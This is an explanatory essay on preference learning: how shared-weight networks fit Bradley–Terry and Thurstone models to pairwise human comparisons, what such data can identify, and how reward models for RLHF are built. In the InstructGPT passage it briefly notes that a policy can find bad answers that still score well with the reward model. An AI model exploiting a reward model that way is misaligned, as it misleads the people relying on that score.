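# Learning a utility function from pairwise human comparisons: what a shared-weight network can recover

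## Utilities, comparisons and shared-weight networks

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to recover what people value from their choices. These choices are usually pairwise comparisons, in which someone looks at two items, such as search results, paintings or chatbot answers, and picks the one they prefer. Given enough comparisons, a neural network can learn to assign a number to every item, including items nobody has compared. Developers of language models use this method to turn human opinion into a training signal. Related methods were used earlier in psychology, economics and chess ratings.

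The network's scores are fairly easy to obtain but harder to interpret. Someone who picks A over B reveals which they prefer, but not by how much. The network might still output 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, and later computations will use that gap of 1.0 as if the person's choice had established it. The scores depend partly on people's comparisons and partly on an engineer's choices, and the output doesn't distinguish between the two.

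### Why ask people to compare

Many people have no number to give when asked directly for an item's utility. Tesauro, who taught a network to play backgammon from an expert's games, explains in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* that experts pick moves without consulting an absolute scoring function, so a database of absolute scores would be very hard to create. Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, give the example of a materials scientist who would struggle to compute a molecule's potential energy but can say which of two molecules is more stable. Numerical ratings also have a calibration problem, because two raters with the same opinions may use a 1-to-5 scale differently. If one of them never gives a 5, the average of their ratings reflects the raters' habits as well as the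 quality of the items.

A direct comparison can contain information that two scores lack, because people don't seem to compare two things by first scoring each one. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each task went to 100 people, some of whom gave scores while the others compared pairs, and the researchers converted the scores into comparisons by checking which was larger. The converted scores had a higher error rate in all seven tasks. For the areas of circles, direct comparisons were wrong 6% of the time and converted scores 18%; for distances between cities, the figures were 17% and 46%. The gap was only 29% against 31% for advertising taglines, where "error" means disagreement between people because no true answer exists. Comparing was also faster in every task (a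 median of 144 seconds against 525 for counting spelling mistakes).

More recent studies find the same pattern where taste is involved. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by comparison and by rating. Agreement between experts, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, which could have explained the difference, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, however, because experts can share a bias. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, also found comparisons quicker and more consistent for judging how well captions fit images,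 though with only eight raters.

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry several. Shah and colleagues found that, under a standard model of each method, the final error depends on the number of items and judgements in the same way for both, so which method is better depends on how noisy each one's judgements are. They recommend trying both on a few items with known answers. Comparisons also don't determine the scale. Zhao and colleagues got a ranking in arbitrary units from experts' comparisons of paintings, and to place it on the 1-to-5 scale they had to use ratings of images on which the experts agreed closely.

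### Utility, order and spacing

A latent utility is a number, not measured directly, that a model assumes underlies a person's choices. A higher number means an option is better for that person. The model only needs people to choose roughly as if they had such numbers, whether or not they do.

Suppose a chatbot gives three answers to the same question, A, B and C, and their utilities for some reader are 2, 1 and 0. Cubing these numbers gives 8, 1 and 0, which keeps the order but changes the spacing. The gap between A and B was equal to the gap between B and C, and now it is seven times as large.

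Ordinal information covers only the order of items, such as "A beats B and B beats C". Cardinal information also covers how far apart they are, such as "the step from B to A is as large as the step from C to B". Shah and colleagues apply the same terms to the questions people answer, calling a comparison an ordinal measurement and a score a cardinal one. Many ordinal measurements taken together may still contain cardinal information.

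A monotone transformation of a utility function is any strictly increasing change of its values, such as cubing. It preserves the order of the values but can change the gaps between them unevenly. An affine transformation multiplies every utility by the same positive number and then adds a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It scales all the gaps equally, so the ratio of one gap to another stays the same. Affine transformations of this kind are a small subset of the monotone ones.

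| Version of the utility | A | B | C | A minus B | B minus C | Ratio of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 10 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply by 3, add 10 (affine) | 16 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cube (monotone, not affine) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

Statisticians say that data identify a utility "up to" some kind of transformation when changes of that kind, and no others, leave every observable choice probability the same. More data of the same sort can't distinguish between the resulting versions. If only the order of the three answers were observable, all four rows of the table would fit equally well, as would 100, 99 and 3, and the data would identify the utility up to a monotone transformation. If the data also fixed the ratio of the gaps, every row but the cubed one would fit, and the utility would be identified up to an affine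 transformation. If the data fixed the gaps themselves, only the first two rows would fit, and the utility would be identified up to an additive constant.

The difference matters when averaging utilities. If A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, a coin flip between A and C is worth as much as B. If those utilities are cubed to give 8, 1 and 0, the coin flip is worth 4 and B is worth 1.

### One network, used twice

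The network that learns the utility is a function, written g, that takes a description of a single item and returns a single number. To predict a comparison, a program runs g on A, runs the same g with the same weights on B, and subtracts the second score from the first. It then passes the difference through the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

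P(A over B) = sigmoid(g(A) − g(B))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. So if g returned 2, 1 and 0 for answers A, B and C, the formula would predict that people choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, and A over C 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that choices follow this formula for some set of utilities. The sigmoid, or any increasing curve used in its place to turn utility differences into probabilities, is called a link function. Training adjusts the weights of g until the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. The network is called "Siamese" because diagrams usually show two identical networks side by side, but there is only one set of weights.

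A more obvious design would feed both items into one large network and train it to output the probability directly. That can predict choices well, but as Huang and colleagues point out, it gives neither item a score, so it yields no utility. Its predictions can also be inconsistent. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2021), in *A Comparison of Contextual and Non-Contextual Preference Ranking for Set Addition Problems*, note that swapping the two inputs may change the answer, and that training on randomly ordered pairs reduces this problem but may not remove it. Such a network can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Sharing weights and subtracting the scores makes both failures impossible, because swapping the items only flips the sign of the difference, and ranking items by real-number scores can't produce a cycle.

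The same property reduces the computation needed to rank items. Ranking 1,000 items takes 1,000 runs of g followed by a sort, whereas a pair-by-pair design might have to evaluate all 499,500 pairs. It also means that g cannot accurately represent a person whose preferences really are circular, however large the network is.

### From backgammon to chatbots

The design goes back to Tesauro's backgammon program, which later authors usually date to 1989. Tesauro built a network from two mirror-image halves, each of which reduced one board position to a single real number, for the reasons of consistency just given. On the largest and hardest class of positions, the new network matched the expert's move 65% of the time, against 58% for an earlier one trained on scores, and it used about 300 weights where the earlier one had 8,000. The two networks also described the board differently, so comparison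 training may not account for all of the improvement. *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network* (Bromley, Guyon and colleagues, 1994) gave the design its name. Its network ran two signatures through sub-networks with identical weights and measured the angle between the resulting lists of features to decide whether the same person had written both. Preference networks subtract scores instead, because a preference has to reverse when the two inputs trade places, while a similarity stays the same.

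Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, gave the method its modern form with RankNet, a web-search ranker that uses the sigmoid of the difference between two outputs of one network. They mention the link to Siamese networks in a footnote. Their data covered 17,004 search queries, two-thirds of them used for training. People had rated the relevance of some of the results, and the researchers used these ratings to form pairs of results within each query. In a retrospective, Microsoft's *RankNet*, Burges recalls that it trained in a couple of hours on one machine, where the previous system had needed several days and a cluster, and that it became the first of three generations of rankers the company shipped. A search engine only needs scores that put results in the right order, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning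 from Human Preferences*, also needed scores they could add up. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a player of Atari games, and fitted a network whose scores, summed over a clip, predicted which clip people would choose. They then trained the robot or player to maximise its total score. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had a good hand-written score.

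That procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now a standard way of training language models. People compare outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and a policy (the model whose behaviour is to change) learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers first trained a language model to imitate answers written by people. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, giving between 6 and 36 pairs. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To build the reward model, the researchers replaced a language model's last layer with a single-number output and trained it on the sigmoid of score differences. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the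 policy to raise its average reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation model, because a policy that drifts far enough can find bad answers that score well. The reward model is thus a shared-weight network in which the "item" is an answer together with its prompt. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this Bradley–Terry form the canonical one.

### "Up to a monotonic transformation"

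Huang and colleagues wanted to use an expert's hunches about where to look to speed up Bayesian optimisation, the search for the lowest point of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. They treated the hunches as a utility, asked the expert for comparisons, and trained a shared-weight network on the answers. They write that the network can learn the utility's shape "up to a monotonic transformation", but not its magnitude or scale. For the three chatbot answers, this means that no number of comparisons can distinguish utilities of 2, 1, 0 from utilities of 8, 1, 0.

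The claim's wording is somewhat inconsistent, because cubing a utility changes its shape in any ordinary sense of the word. The claim also assumes an expert who always picks the item with the higher utility, whereas the network's formula allows for people who sometimes don't. That formula predicts that A is chosen over B 73% of the time under the first set of utilities and 99.9% of the time under the second.

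Two claims in work on language models are easy to confuse with the one made by Huang and colleagues. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to be right up to a monotonic transformation, because it is used to pick out the better answer. This is a claim about what the reward model needs, and it could be true even if comparisons reveal much more. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model identify only differences in reward. Cubing the utilities changes the difference between A and B from 1 to 7, so Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues can't both be right about the same kind of data.

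## Why choice probabilities are modelled as a sigmoid of a utility difference

If people always chose the item with the higher utility, every choice probability would be 0 or 1, and choices would not distinguish a small utility gap from a large one. In practice, people contradict themselves and each other, more often when two items are close in utility. The Bradley–Terry model uses the frequency of these contradictions to measure utility gaps, and its formula follows from assumptions about how they arise.

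Suppose a reader compares chatbot answers A and B, whose utilities are u(A) and u(B). The reader doesn't perceive these exactly. On a given occasion A seems to be worth u(A) + e(A), where e(A) is a random error that can be positive or negative, and B seems to be worth u(B) + e(B). The reader picks whichever seems to be worth more, so A wins when

u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B), or equivalently e(B) − e(A) < u(A) − u(B).

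The utility gap on the right is fixed and the difference between the errors on the left is random, so the probability of choosing A is the probability that the error difference falls below the utility gap. Every assumption about the errors gives a link function, and the sigmoid comes from one particular assumption.

### Gumbel errors and the sigmoid

The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long tail to the right. The probability that a Gumbel error is below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen ways to arrive at Bradley–Terry, and they credit the Gumbel route to work by Thompson and Singh in 1967. It takes four steps, in which v(A) is short for exp(u(A)) and v(B) for exp(u(B)):

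- The probability that B seems to be worth less than x is exp(−v(B)·exp(−x)).
- The probability density for A seeming to be worth exactly x is v(A)·exp(−x)·exp(−v(A)·exp(−x)).
- A wins at x if both things happen. The errors are independent, so the two expressions multiply to give v(A)·exp(−x)·exp(−(v(A) + v(B))·exp(−x)).
- Apart from a constant factor, this is again a Gumbel density, with v(A) + v(B) where v(A) used to be. A density sums to 1 over all values of x, so only the constant factor is left, which is v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)).

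Dividing the top and bottom by v(A) gives 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))), which is the sigmoid of the utility difference. With utilities of 2 for A and 1 for B, v(A) is 7.39 and v(B) is 2.72, so the probability of choosing A is 7.39/10.11, or 0.731, as before.

Thompson and Singh expected Gumbel errors because they thought an impression might result from many small stimuli. If the strongest stimulus determines the impression, the errors tend towards a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus, whereas if the average determines it, they tend towards a Gaussian. But pairwise choices can't confirm that the errors are Gumbel. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that some other error distributions produce exactly the same pairwise probabilities, and that the Gumbel is the only one left once people also choose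 among three items.

### Gaussian errors and Thurstone's model

The idea of random impressions is older than the Gumbel derivation. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered people comparing weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. He reasoned that the impression an item makes must fluctuate, because an observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He assumed that the fluctuations follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

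The difference between two independent Gaussian errors, each with standard deviation s, is also Gaussian, with standard deviation s√2. So the probability of choosing A is Φ((u(A) − u(B))/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Like the sigmoid, Φ is S-shaped and equals 0.5 when the two utilities are equal.

This is Case V, the simplest of Thurstone's five versions of the law. The general version lets each item fluctuate by a different amount and lets the errors on the two items be correlated. Thurstone thought Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal fluctuations to prove more useful. Bradley–Terry makes the same simplification as Case V, treating an ambiguous answer and a clear one as equally noisy.

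Thurstone regarded the normal curve as partly a definition. He spaced items on the scale so that the impressions of one item formed a normal curve. The test was whether the same spacing gave normal curves for all the other items. He wrote in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* that the normal distribution is "not blindly assumed. It is tested for", and he suggested that others try different shapes.

### Luce's choice rule

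In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula as the Gumbel derivation without mentioning errors. His choice axiom holds that the relative chance of choosing one option over another doesn't depend on what else is on offer. If a customer chooses coffee twice as often as tea when milk is also available, they should still do so when the milk runs out.

To derive the formula from the axiom, let v(A) be the probability of choosing A from the full set of options, and likewise for B. When only A and B are available, the ratio of their probabilities is still v(A) to v(B), and they must sum to 1, so the probability of choosing A is v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)). If utility is defined as the logarithm of v, this is the sigmoid of A's utility minus B's.

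In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recalls that he and Terry simply postulated this ratio in 1952, as an extension of the ordinary binomial model, and that Zermelo had already proposed it for chess in the 1920s. In *Response Strengths and Choice Probability*, Bower (1960) reports a small test of the axiom. He asked 170 students to choose between four colour schemes for cars, shown in pairs, in threes and all together. The average ratio between the chances of choosing two given schemes was 2.15 in pairs, 2.21 in threes and 2.19 in fours. These averages are nearly constant, although Bower concedes that ratios from so few people vary a lot by chance.

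Yellott connected Luce's axiom with Thurstone's errors through a weaker requirement. If someone is offered one cup each of coffee, tea and milk, and then ten identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that they should be equally likely to choose coffee both times. If every cup gets its own independent error, only Gumbel errors guarantee this. Taking the best of ten Gumbel impressions raises the impression of each drink by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. With Gaussian errors the spread shrinks, so the person would choose their favourite drink more often when offered the extra cups.

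For language models, the assumption is part of the training loss. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual way of training a reward model is correctly specified if annotators follow Luce's rule. Whether annotators do follow it is, in the paper's words, "essentially an empirical question".

### One person who wavers, or many who differ

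A 0.731 probability of choosing A can describe a single reader who wavers, and would choose A about 731 times if asked 1,000 times with no memory of earlier answers. It can also describe a group of 1,000 readers in which 731 would always choose A and 269 would always choose B, so the randomness comes only from which reader gets the question.

Thurstone first modelled a single person whose judgments vary. He wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that his law of comparative judgment applies ideally when one observer judges each pair several hundred times. He extended it to a group whose members each judge a pair once, but noted that this needs an extra assumption about how opinions are distributed, which is safe only if the group isn't "split in some curious way".

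In their population version for reward models, Sun and colleagues assume that every response has a fixed utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the annotator always picks the response with the higher total. They also assume that the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution for every prompt and pair of responses. Independent Gumbel biases would produce this distribution. Using the same distribution throughout is a strong assumption, because it implies that people's opinions vary as much about two proofs of a theorem as about two jokes. Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the randomness lies in the act of comparing.

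With one answer per person, the data look identical in both situations. Bradley gives an example from the 1952 paper, in which two judges tasted pork from pigs on three different diets. One judge preferred the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons and the other in 7 of 10. Together they preferred it in 8 of 20, about what a single judge who could barely taste the difference would produce. Repeating the question to the same people would distinguish the two situations.

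A large utility gap can mean that one person who sometimes wavers can reliably tell which item is better, or that a large majority of people with firm preferences prefer the same item. Neither is quite the same as how much better the item is. Almost everyone would take $10.01 over $10.00 every time, so the model would assign the extra cent a very large gap, though it adds little value.

### Utility is measured in units of noise

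So far the Gumbel errors have had a scale of 1. If they are b times as large, the probability of choosing A becomes sigmoid((u(A) − u(B))/b). The noise scale b appears only as the divisor of a utility difference, so utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with a noise scale of 1 give the same probabilities as utilities of 20, 10 and 0 with a noise scale of 10.

Software deals with this by setting b to 1, so a learned gap of 1 equals one unit of noise. If the reader of the three chatbot answers were tired and made errors twice as large, the fitted utilities would shrink from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 0.5 and 0, even though the reader's tastes hadn't changed.

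Yellott proves the equivalent result for Thurstone's Case V, where neither the size of the errors nor the correlation between them can be inferred from choices. An error shared by both options cancels in the utility difference. In Thurstone's example, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both samples of handwriting, so the choice between them is unaffected.

### Odds multiply along a chain

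The assumptions have a consequence that doesn't mention utilities and that anyone can check. The odds of A over B are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, and under Bradley–Terry they equal exp(u(A) − u(B)). Since the gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C,

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C).

In the running example, the odds at each step are 0.731/0.269, or 2.72. Multiplying them gives odds of 7.39, or a probability of 0.881 that A is chosen over C.

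Conversely, if the odds multiply along every chain, we can pick any item as a reference and define each item's utility as the logarithm of its odds of being chosen over the reference. The sigmoid of the utility differences then reproduces all the choice probabilities. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) names this product rule as the classical characterisation of Luce's model for choices between two options. If the rule fails by more than chance explains, no utilities can make Bradley–Terry fit.

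Bower checked the rule against experiments with rats and with students:

| Choosers | Chain | Predicted by the product rule | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats (Young's experiment) | Sugar over wheat 55%, wheat over casein 70% | Sugar over casein 74% | 73.8% |
| Students (Estes's experiment) | Car colours: 71%, then 73% | 87% | 89% |
| Students (Bower's experiment) | Car colours: 65%, then 55% | 70% | 71% |

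These results fit Thurstone's model about as well as they fit the sigmoid, so they don't give much reason to prefer the sigmoid. In Thurstone's model, each probability corresponds to a point on the normal curve, called its normal score, and these scores add along a chain. For the rats and their sugar, adding them also gives 74%.

### How hard it is to tell the curves apart

In the running example, a probability of 0.731 corresponds to a normal score of 0.616. Two such steps add up to 1.232, so Thurstone's model predicts that people choose A over C 89.1% of the time. Bradley–Terry predicts 88.1%.

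Detecting a difference of one percentage point takes thousands of answers per pair. If the true probability is p, the share of n independent answers that favour A has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. Setting 1.96 × √(0.881 × 0.119/n) equal to 0.01 gives n ≈ 4,000 repeats of a single pair, assuming the probabilities for the other two pairs are already known. If all three are estimated from the same number of answers, errors in the prediction roughly double the requirement, to about 8,000 repeats per pair.

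Ordinary datasets fall far short of this. Sun and colleagues describe a public arena in which people have compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, an average of about 200 comparisons per pair. They note that in reward-model training, a response typically appears in a single comparison. Pooling many pairs helps, but a discrepancy of one percentage point could then have many other causes. Bower concluded in 1960 that choosing between the two models on such data was impractical, and Hamilton and colleagues still describe the fitted models as usually very similar.

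The models' predictions diverge when choices are nearly certain. The table below extends the running example to a longer ranked list of answers, in which people choose each answer over the next one 73.1% of the time. An upset occurs when someone chooses the lower-ranked answer.

| Steps apart | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone | Upsets, Bradley–Terry | Upsets, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1 in 3.7 | 1 in 3.7 |
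| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% | 1 in 8.4 | 1 in 9.2 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% | 1 in 21 | 1 in 31 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1 in 56 | 1 in 146 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.99% | 1 in 404 | 1 in 9,100 |

When the utility gap between two answers is large, each extra step cuts how often people choose the lower-utility answer by a factor of about 2.7 under Bradley–Terry, whereas under Thurstone's model the factor keeps growing. The two models therefore also space answers differently. If people choose one answer over another 99.9% of the time, the two answers are 6.9 steps apart under Bradley–Terry and 5.0 steps apart under Thurstone's model.

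One of Bower's own experiments falls in this range. Rats chose six food pellets over two 99.2% of the time, and four over two 96% of the time. From these figures, Bradley–Terry's product rule predicts that they would choose six over four 83.5% of the time, and Thurstone's model, which adds normal scores, predicts 74.5%. The observed figure was 83.3%, which is much closer to the sigmoid's prediction, but both predictions are very sensitive to the 99.2% figure. If the true rate were 99.7%, Bradley–Terry would predict 93% and Thurstone's model 84%, so Thurstone's model would appear to fit better. Near-certain choices can distinguish the models only if we know precisely how often the less preferred option is chosen, and a few careless answers can change that rate greatly.

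### What speaks for each link

The link functions fit almost equally well, so people mostly choose one for other reasons. Bradley compares this to choosing between logit and probit curves in biology, where the results are also usually very similar.

The normal curve is the natural choice if errors are the sum of many small influences. It also extends easily to Thurstone's more general cases, where some items are more ambiguous than others or the errors on two items are related. If the utilities themselves are uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution, that uncertainty adds to the variance of the noise and the formula keeps its form.

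The sigmoid is easier to calculate with, since it needs no integral. It also extends directly to choices among more than two items. Bower notes that with six options, five pairwise probabilities are enough to predict the other 124 numbers that describe every possible choice. When each item has a separate utility and the set of comparisons is fixed, the number of times each item won contains all the information in the data about the utilities. Hamilton and colleagues use this property to derive the model another way. Sun and colleagues also mention a better empirical fit, citing work on chess ratings.

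A single careless click can also distort the fitted utilities much more under Thurstone's normal curve than under the sigmoid. The training loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice actually made. If someone chooses the lower-utility item from a pair six steps apart, the loss is 6.0 under Bradley–Terry and 9.1 under Thurstone's model. As the gap widens, the first loss grows in proportion to it and the second roughly in proportion to its square.

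## What pairwise choices can and cannot identify

Even if a researcher had unlimited comparisons of every pair of items, and so knew each choice probability exactly, some uncertainty about the utilities would remain, because different utilities can produce the same probabilities. How much remains depends on the noise in people's answers and on what the researcher assumes about that noise.

To find out, we can take two sets of utilities that predict the same choices and work out how they can differ.

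### Answers without noise

A reader who always picks the answer with the higher utility makes the same choices whether three answers have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 or 8, 1 and 0. Any other strictly increasing change to the utilities also leaves the choices the same, because it never alters which of two numbers is larger.

Conversely, suppose utilities u and v predict the same comparison results, and the reader reports ties as ties. Then items with equal u have equal v, and items with higher u have higher v, so v is a strictly increasing function of u. The data therefore identify the utility only up to a strictly increasing transformation. This remains true however many items are compared. Even if a thousand answers ranked between A and B, the comparisons would not show how far apart A and B are in utility.

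Huang and colleagues made their claim about monotonic transformations in this setting, where it holds exactly. But the sigmoid in their network is a model of noisy choices, so the spacing of the network's scores must come from the network and its training.

Many economists hold that choices reveal only how a person ranks the options. In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) divide this doctrine, which they call ordinalism, into three claims: utility functions only represent preferences, preferences only rank options, and choices only reveal the ranking. If preferences are only rankings, it makes no sense to say that someone prefers hot chocolate to coffee more than they prefer tea to herbal tea.

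Noiseless answers can fix the spacing if the researcher restricts the form of the utility. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, and a reader prefers an answer that scores 0.2 higher on accuracy to one that scores 0.6 higher on brevity. Then the weight on accuracy must be more than three times the weight on brevity, so it exceeds 0.75. More well-chosen pairs can narrow the range as far as we like. The restriction also rules out cubing the utility, because the cube of a weighted sum isn't a weighted sum of the same features. But the spacing depends on linearity, which a flexible neural network doesn't impose.

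Even with this restriction, correct predictions don't guarantee correct utilities. If one answer in every pair is better on both features, all weights predict the same choices. Ge and colleagues show that without noise, the number of comparisons needed to predict new choices grows only in proportion to the number of features. But recovering the weights from randomly drawn pairs can take impractically many comparisons, even without noise.

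### Noise with a known link

Now let the reader waver as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so we can run it backwards, from a probability to a utility difference:

u(A) − u(B) = log( P(A over B) / P(B over A) )

In the running example, the odds of A over B are 2.72, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1. The same calculation gives 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. If we set C's utility to 0, we recover 1 for B and 2 for A.

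Any other utilities that predict these probabilities must have the same differences, so they are 2, 1 and 0 with the same constant added to each. The same argument works for Thurstone's normal curve or any other known, strictly increasing link. The differences are in units of noise. If we know the link's shape but want utilities in some other unit, the choices don't determine their common scale either.

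Cubing the utilities now changes the predictions:

| Choice | Utilities 2, 1, 0 | Utilities 8, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 0.999 |
| B over C | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| A over C | 0.881 | 0.9997 |

Ten comparisons of A with B would usually be enough to distinguish utilities of 2 and 1 from utilities of 8 and 1. B wins at least one comparison in 96% of sets of ten in the first case, but in fewer than 1% in the second.

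The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the claim by Huang and colleagues are therefore both correct, but under different assumptions. The survey assumes that a person's answers vary in a known way, while Huang and colleagues assume that the person never contradicts themselves.

The result requires choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite log odds and show only that a gap is very large relative to the noise. It also depends on the convention of subtracting utilities. Luce's formula, v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)), gives the same probabilities when the utilities are replaced by their exponentials, 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The gap between A and B is then 2.7 times the gap between B and C, although the original gaps are equal. Baccelli and Mongin call such utilities "relatively cardinal", because they are unique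 up to an affine transformation only within a chosen format, here subtraction. We can't tell from the choices whether people "really" have the original utilities or their exponentials.

A perfect fit to the Bradley–Terry model does not show that anyone's preferences produced the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry formula holds whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. Each response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often the winning source produces it to how often the losing source does.

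Suppose a developer labels every response from a strong model as better than every response from a weak one. The weak model gives answers A, B and C equally often, and the strong model gives them 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% of the time. When A is paired with B, A is labeled better in 66.5/(66.5 + 24.5), or 73.1%, of cases. This rate and those for the other two pairs match the running example, so a network trained on these labels would recover the same utilities of 2, 1 and 0, even though no one compared the answers themselves.

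### Separate groups and the prompt offset

Odds multiply along a chain, so comparing A with B and B with C is enough to measure the gap in utility between A and C, provided the model also holds for that uncompared pair. Without that assumption, the guarantee that Pukdee and colleagues prove covers only pairs that can appear in the data.

If no chain of comparisons connects two items, the data cannot identify the difference between their utilities. Suppose people also compare answers D and E with each other but never with A, B or C. Adding 50 to the utilities of both D and E leaves their difference unchanged and affects no other comparison. Each connected group of items therefore has its own free constant.

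In reward-model training, annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt forms at least one separate group. We can add a constant, the prompt offset, to the scores of all responses to one prompt without changing any predicted choice. For example, a reward model might give three poems about autumn scores of 2, 1 and 0, and three answers to a tax question scores of 12, 11 and 10. Scores of −5, −6 and −7 for the tax answers would fit the comparisons equally well, so the comparisons can't establish whether the tax answers are better than the poems. With 10,000 prompts and four responses to each, comparisons can fix at most 30,000 independent differences among 40,000 scores, which leaves 10,000 offsets free.

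The network still outputs a definite number for every response, so the offsets must come from something other than the comparisons, such as the network's design or its starting weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, only the weights that affect differences between responses are identifiable. Prompt length, for example, is the same for both responses and cancels out, so comparisons contain no information about its weight. A developer can set the average score for each prompt to zero, but this convention doesn't measure whether the poems are better than the tax answers. Comparing a poem directly with a tax answer would link the two groups' scores, if people could make sense of the question.

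Even the gaps are comparable across prompts only if people's judgements are equally noisy for every prompt.

### An unknown link

In practice, nobody knows the exact link. A weaker assumption is that the probability of choosing A over B is F(u(A) − u(B)), where F is some strictly increasing function that is the same for every pair. A higher probability then still means a larger utility difference, although we can't calculate that difference by inverting F, because we don't know F. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, define a utility function as one for which one choice probability is at least as high as another exactly when the corresponding utility difference is at least as large.

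With only a few items and an unknown link, choice probabilities may barely constrain the spacing between utilities. Suppose a reader chooses A over B 75% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. We can set A's utility to 1 and C's to 0, since an unknown link can be adjusted for any change of unit. B must then be closer to C than to A, so its utility is between 0 and 0.5. It could be 0.4, with a link that turns gaps of 0.4, 0.6 and 1 into probabilities of 70%, 75% and 88%. It could also be 0.01, with a link that assigns the same probabilities to gaps of 0.01, 0.99 and 1.

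The running example is more informative because people choose A over B as often as they choose B over C. Under any strictly increasing link, the two utility gaps must therefore be equal, so B is exactly halfway between A and C. This rules out utilities of 8, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, because gaps of 7 and 1 would give different probabilities.

Davidson and Marschak call an item like B a stochastic midpoint. With a large enough collection of items, we could look for another midway between A and B and one midway between B and C, then keep halving every interval in the same way. After ten rounds of halving, the items would form a scale with 1,024 equal steps between A and C. Any other item would lie on a step or between two neighbouring ones. We would then know the ratios of all the gaps to within a small error, and could also find the link from how often people choose an item over another a given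 number of steps below it.

Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, turned this idea into a theorem. In Davidson and Marschak's summary, a utility function of this kind exists, and is unique up to an affine transformation, under three conditions:

- The collection has no holes. If people choose one item over A with a probability above q and another with a probability below q, there is some item that they choose over A with a probability of exactly q.
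- If the probability of A over B is at least as high as that of C over D, then the probability of A over C is at least as high as that of B over D.
- The probability of A over C depends continuously on the probabilities of A over B and B over C.

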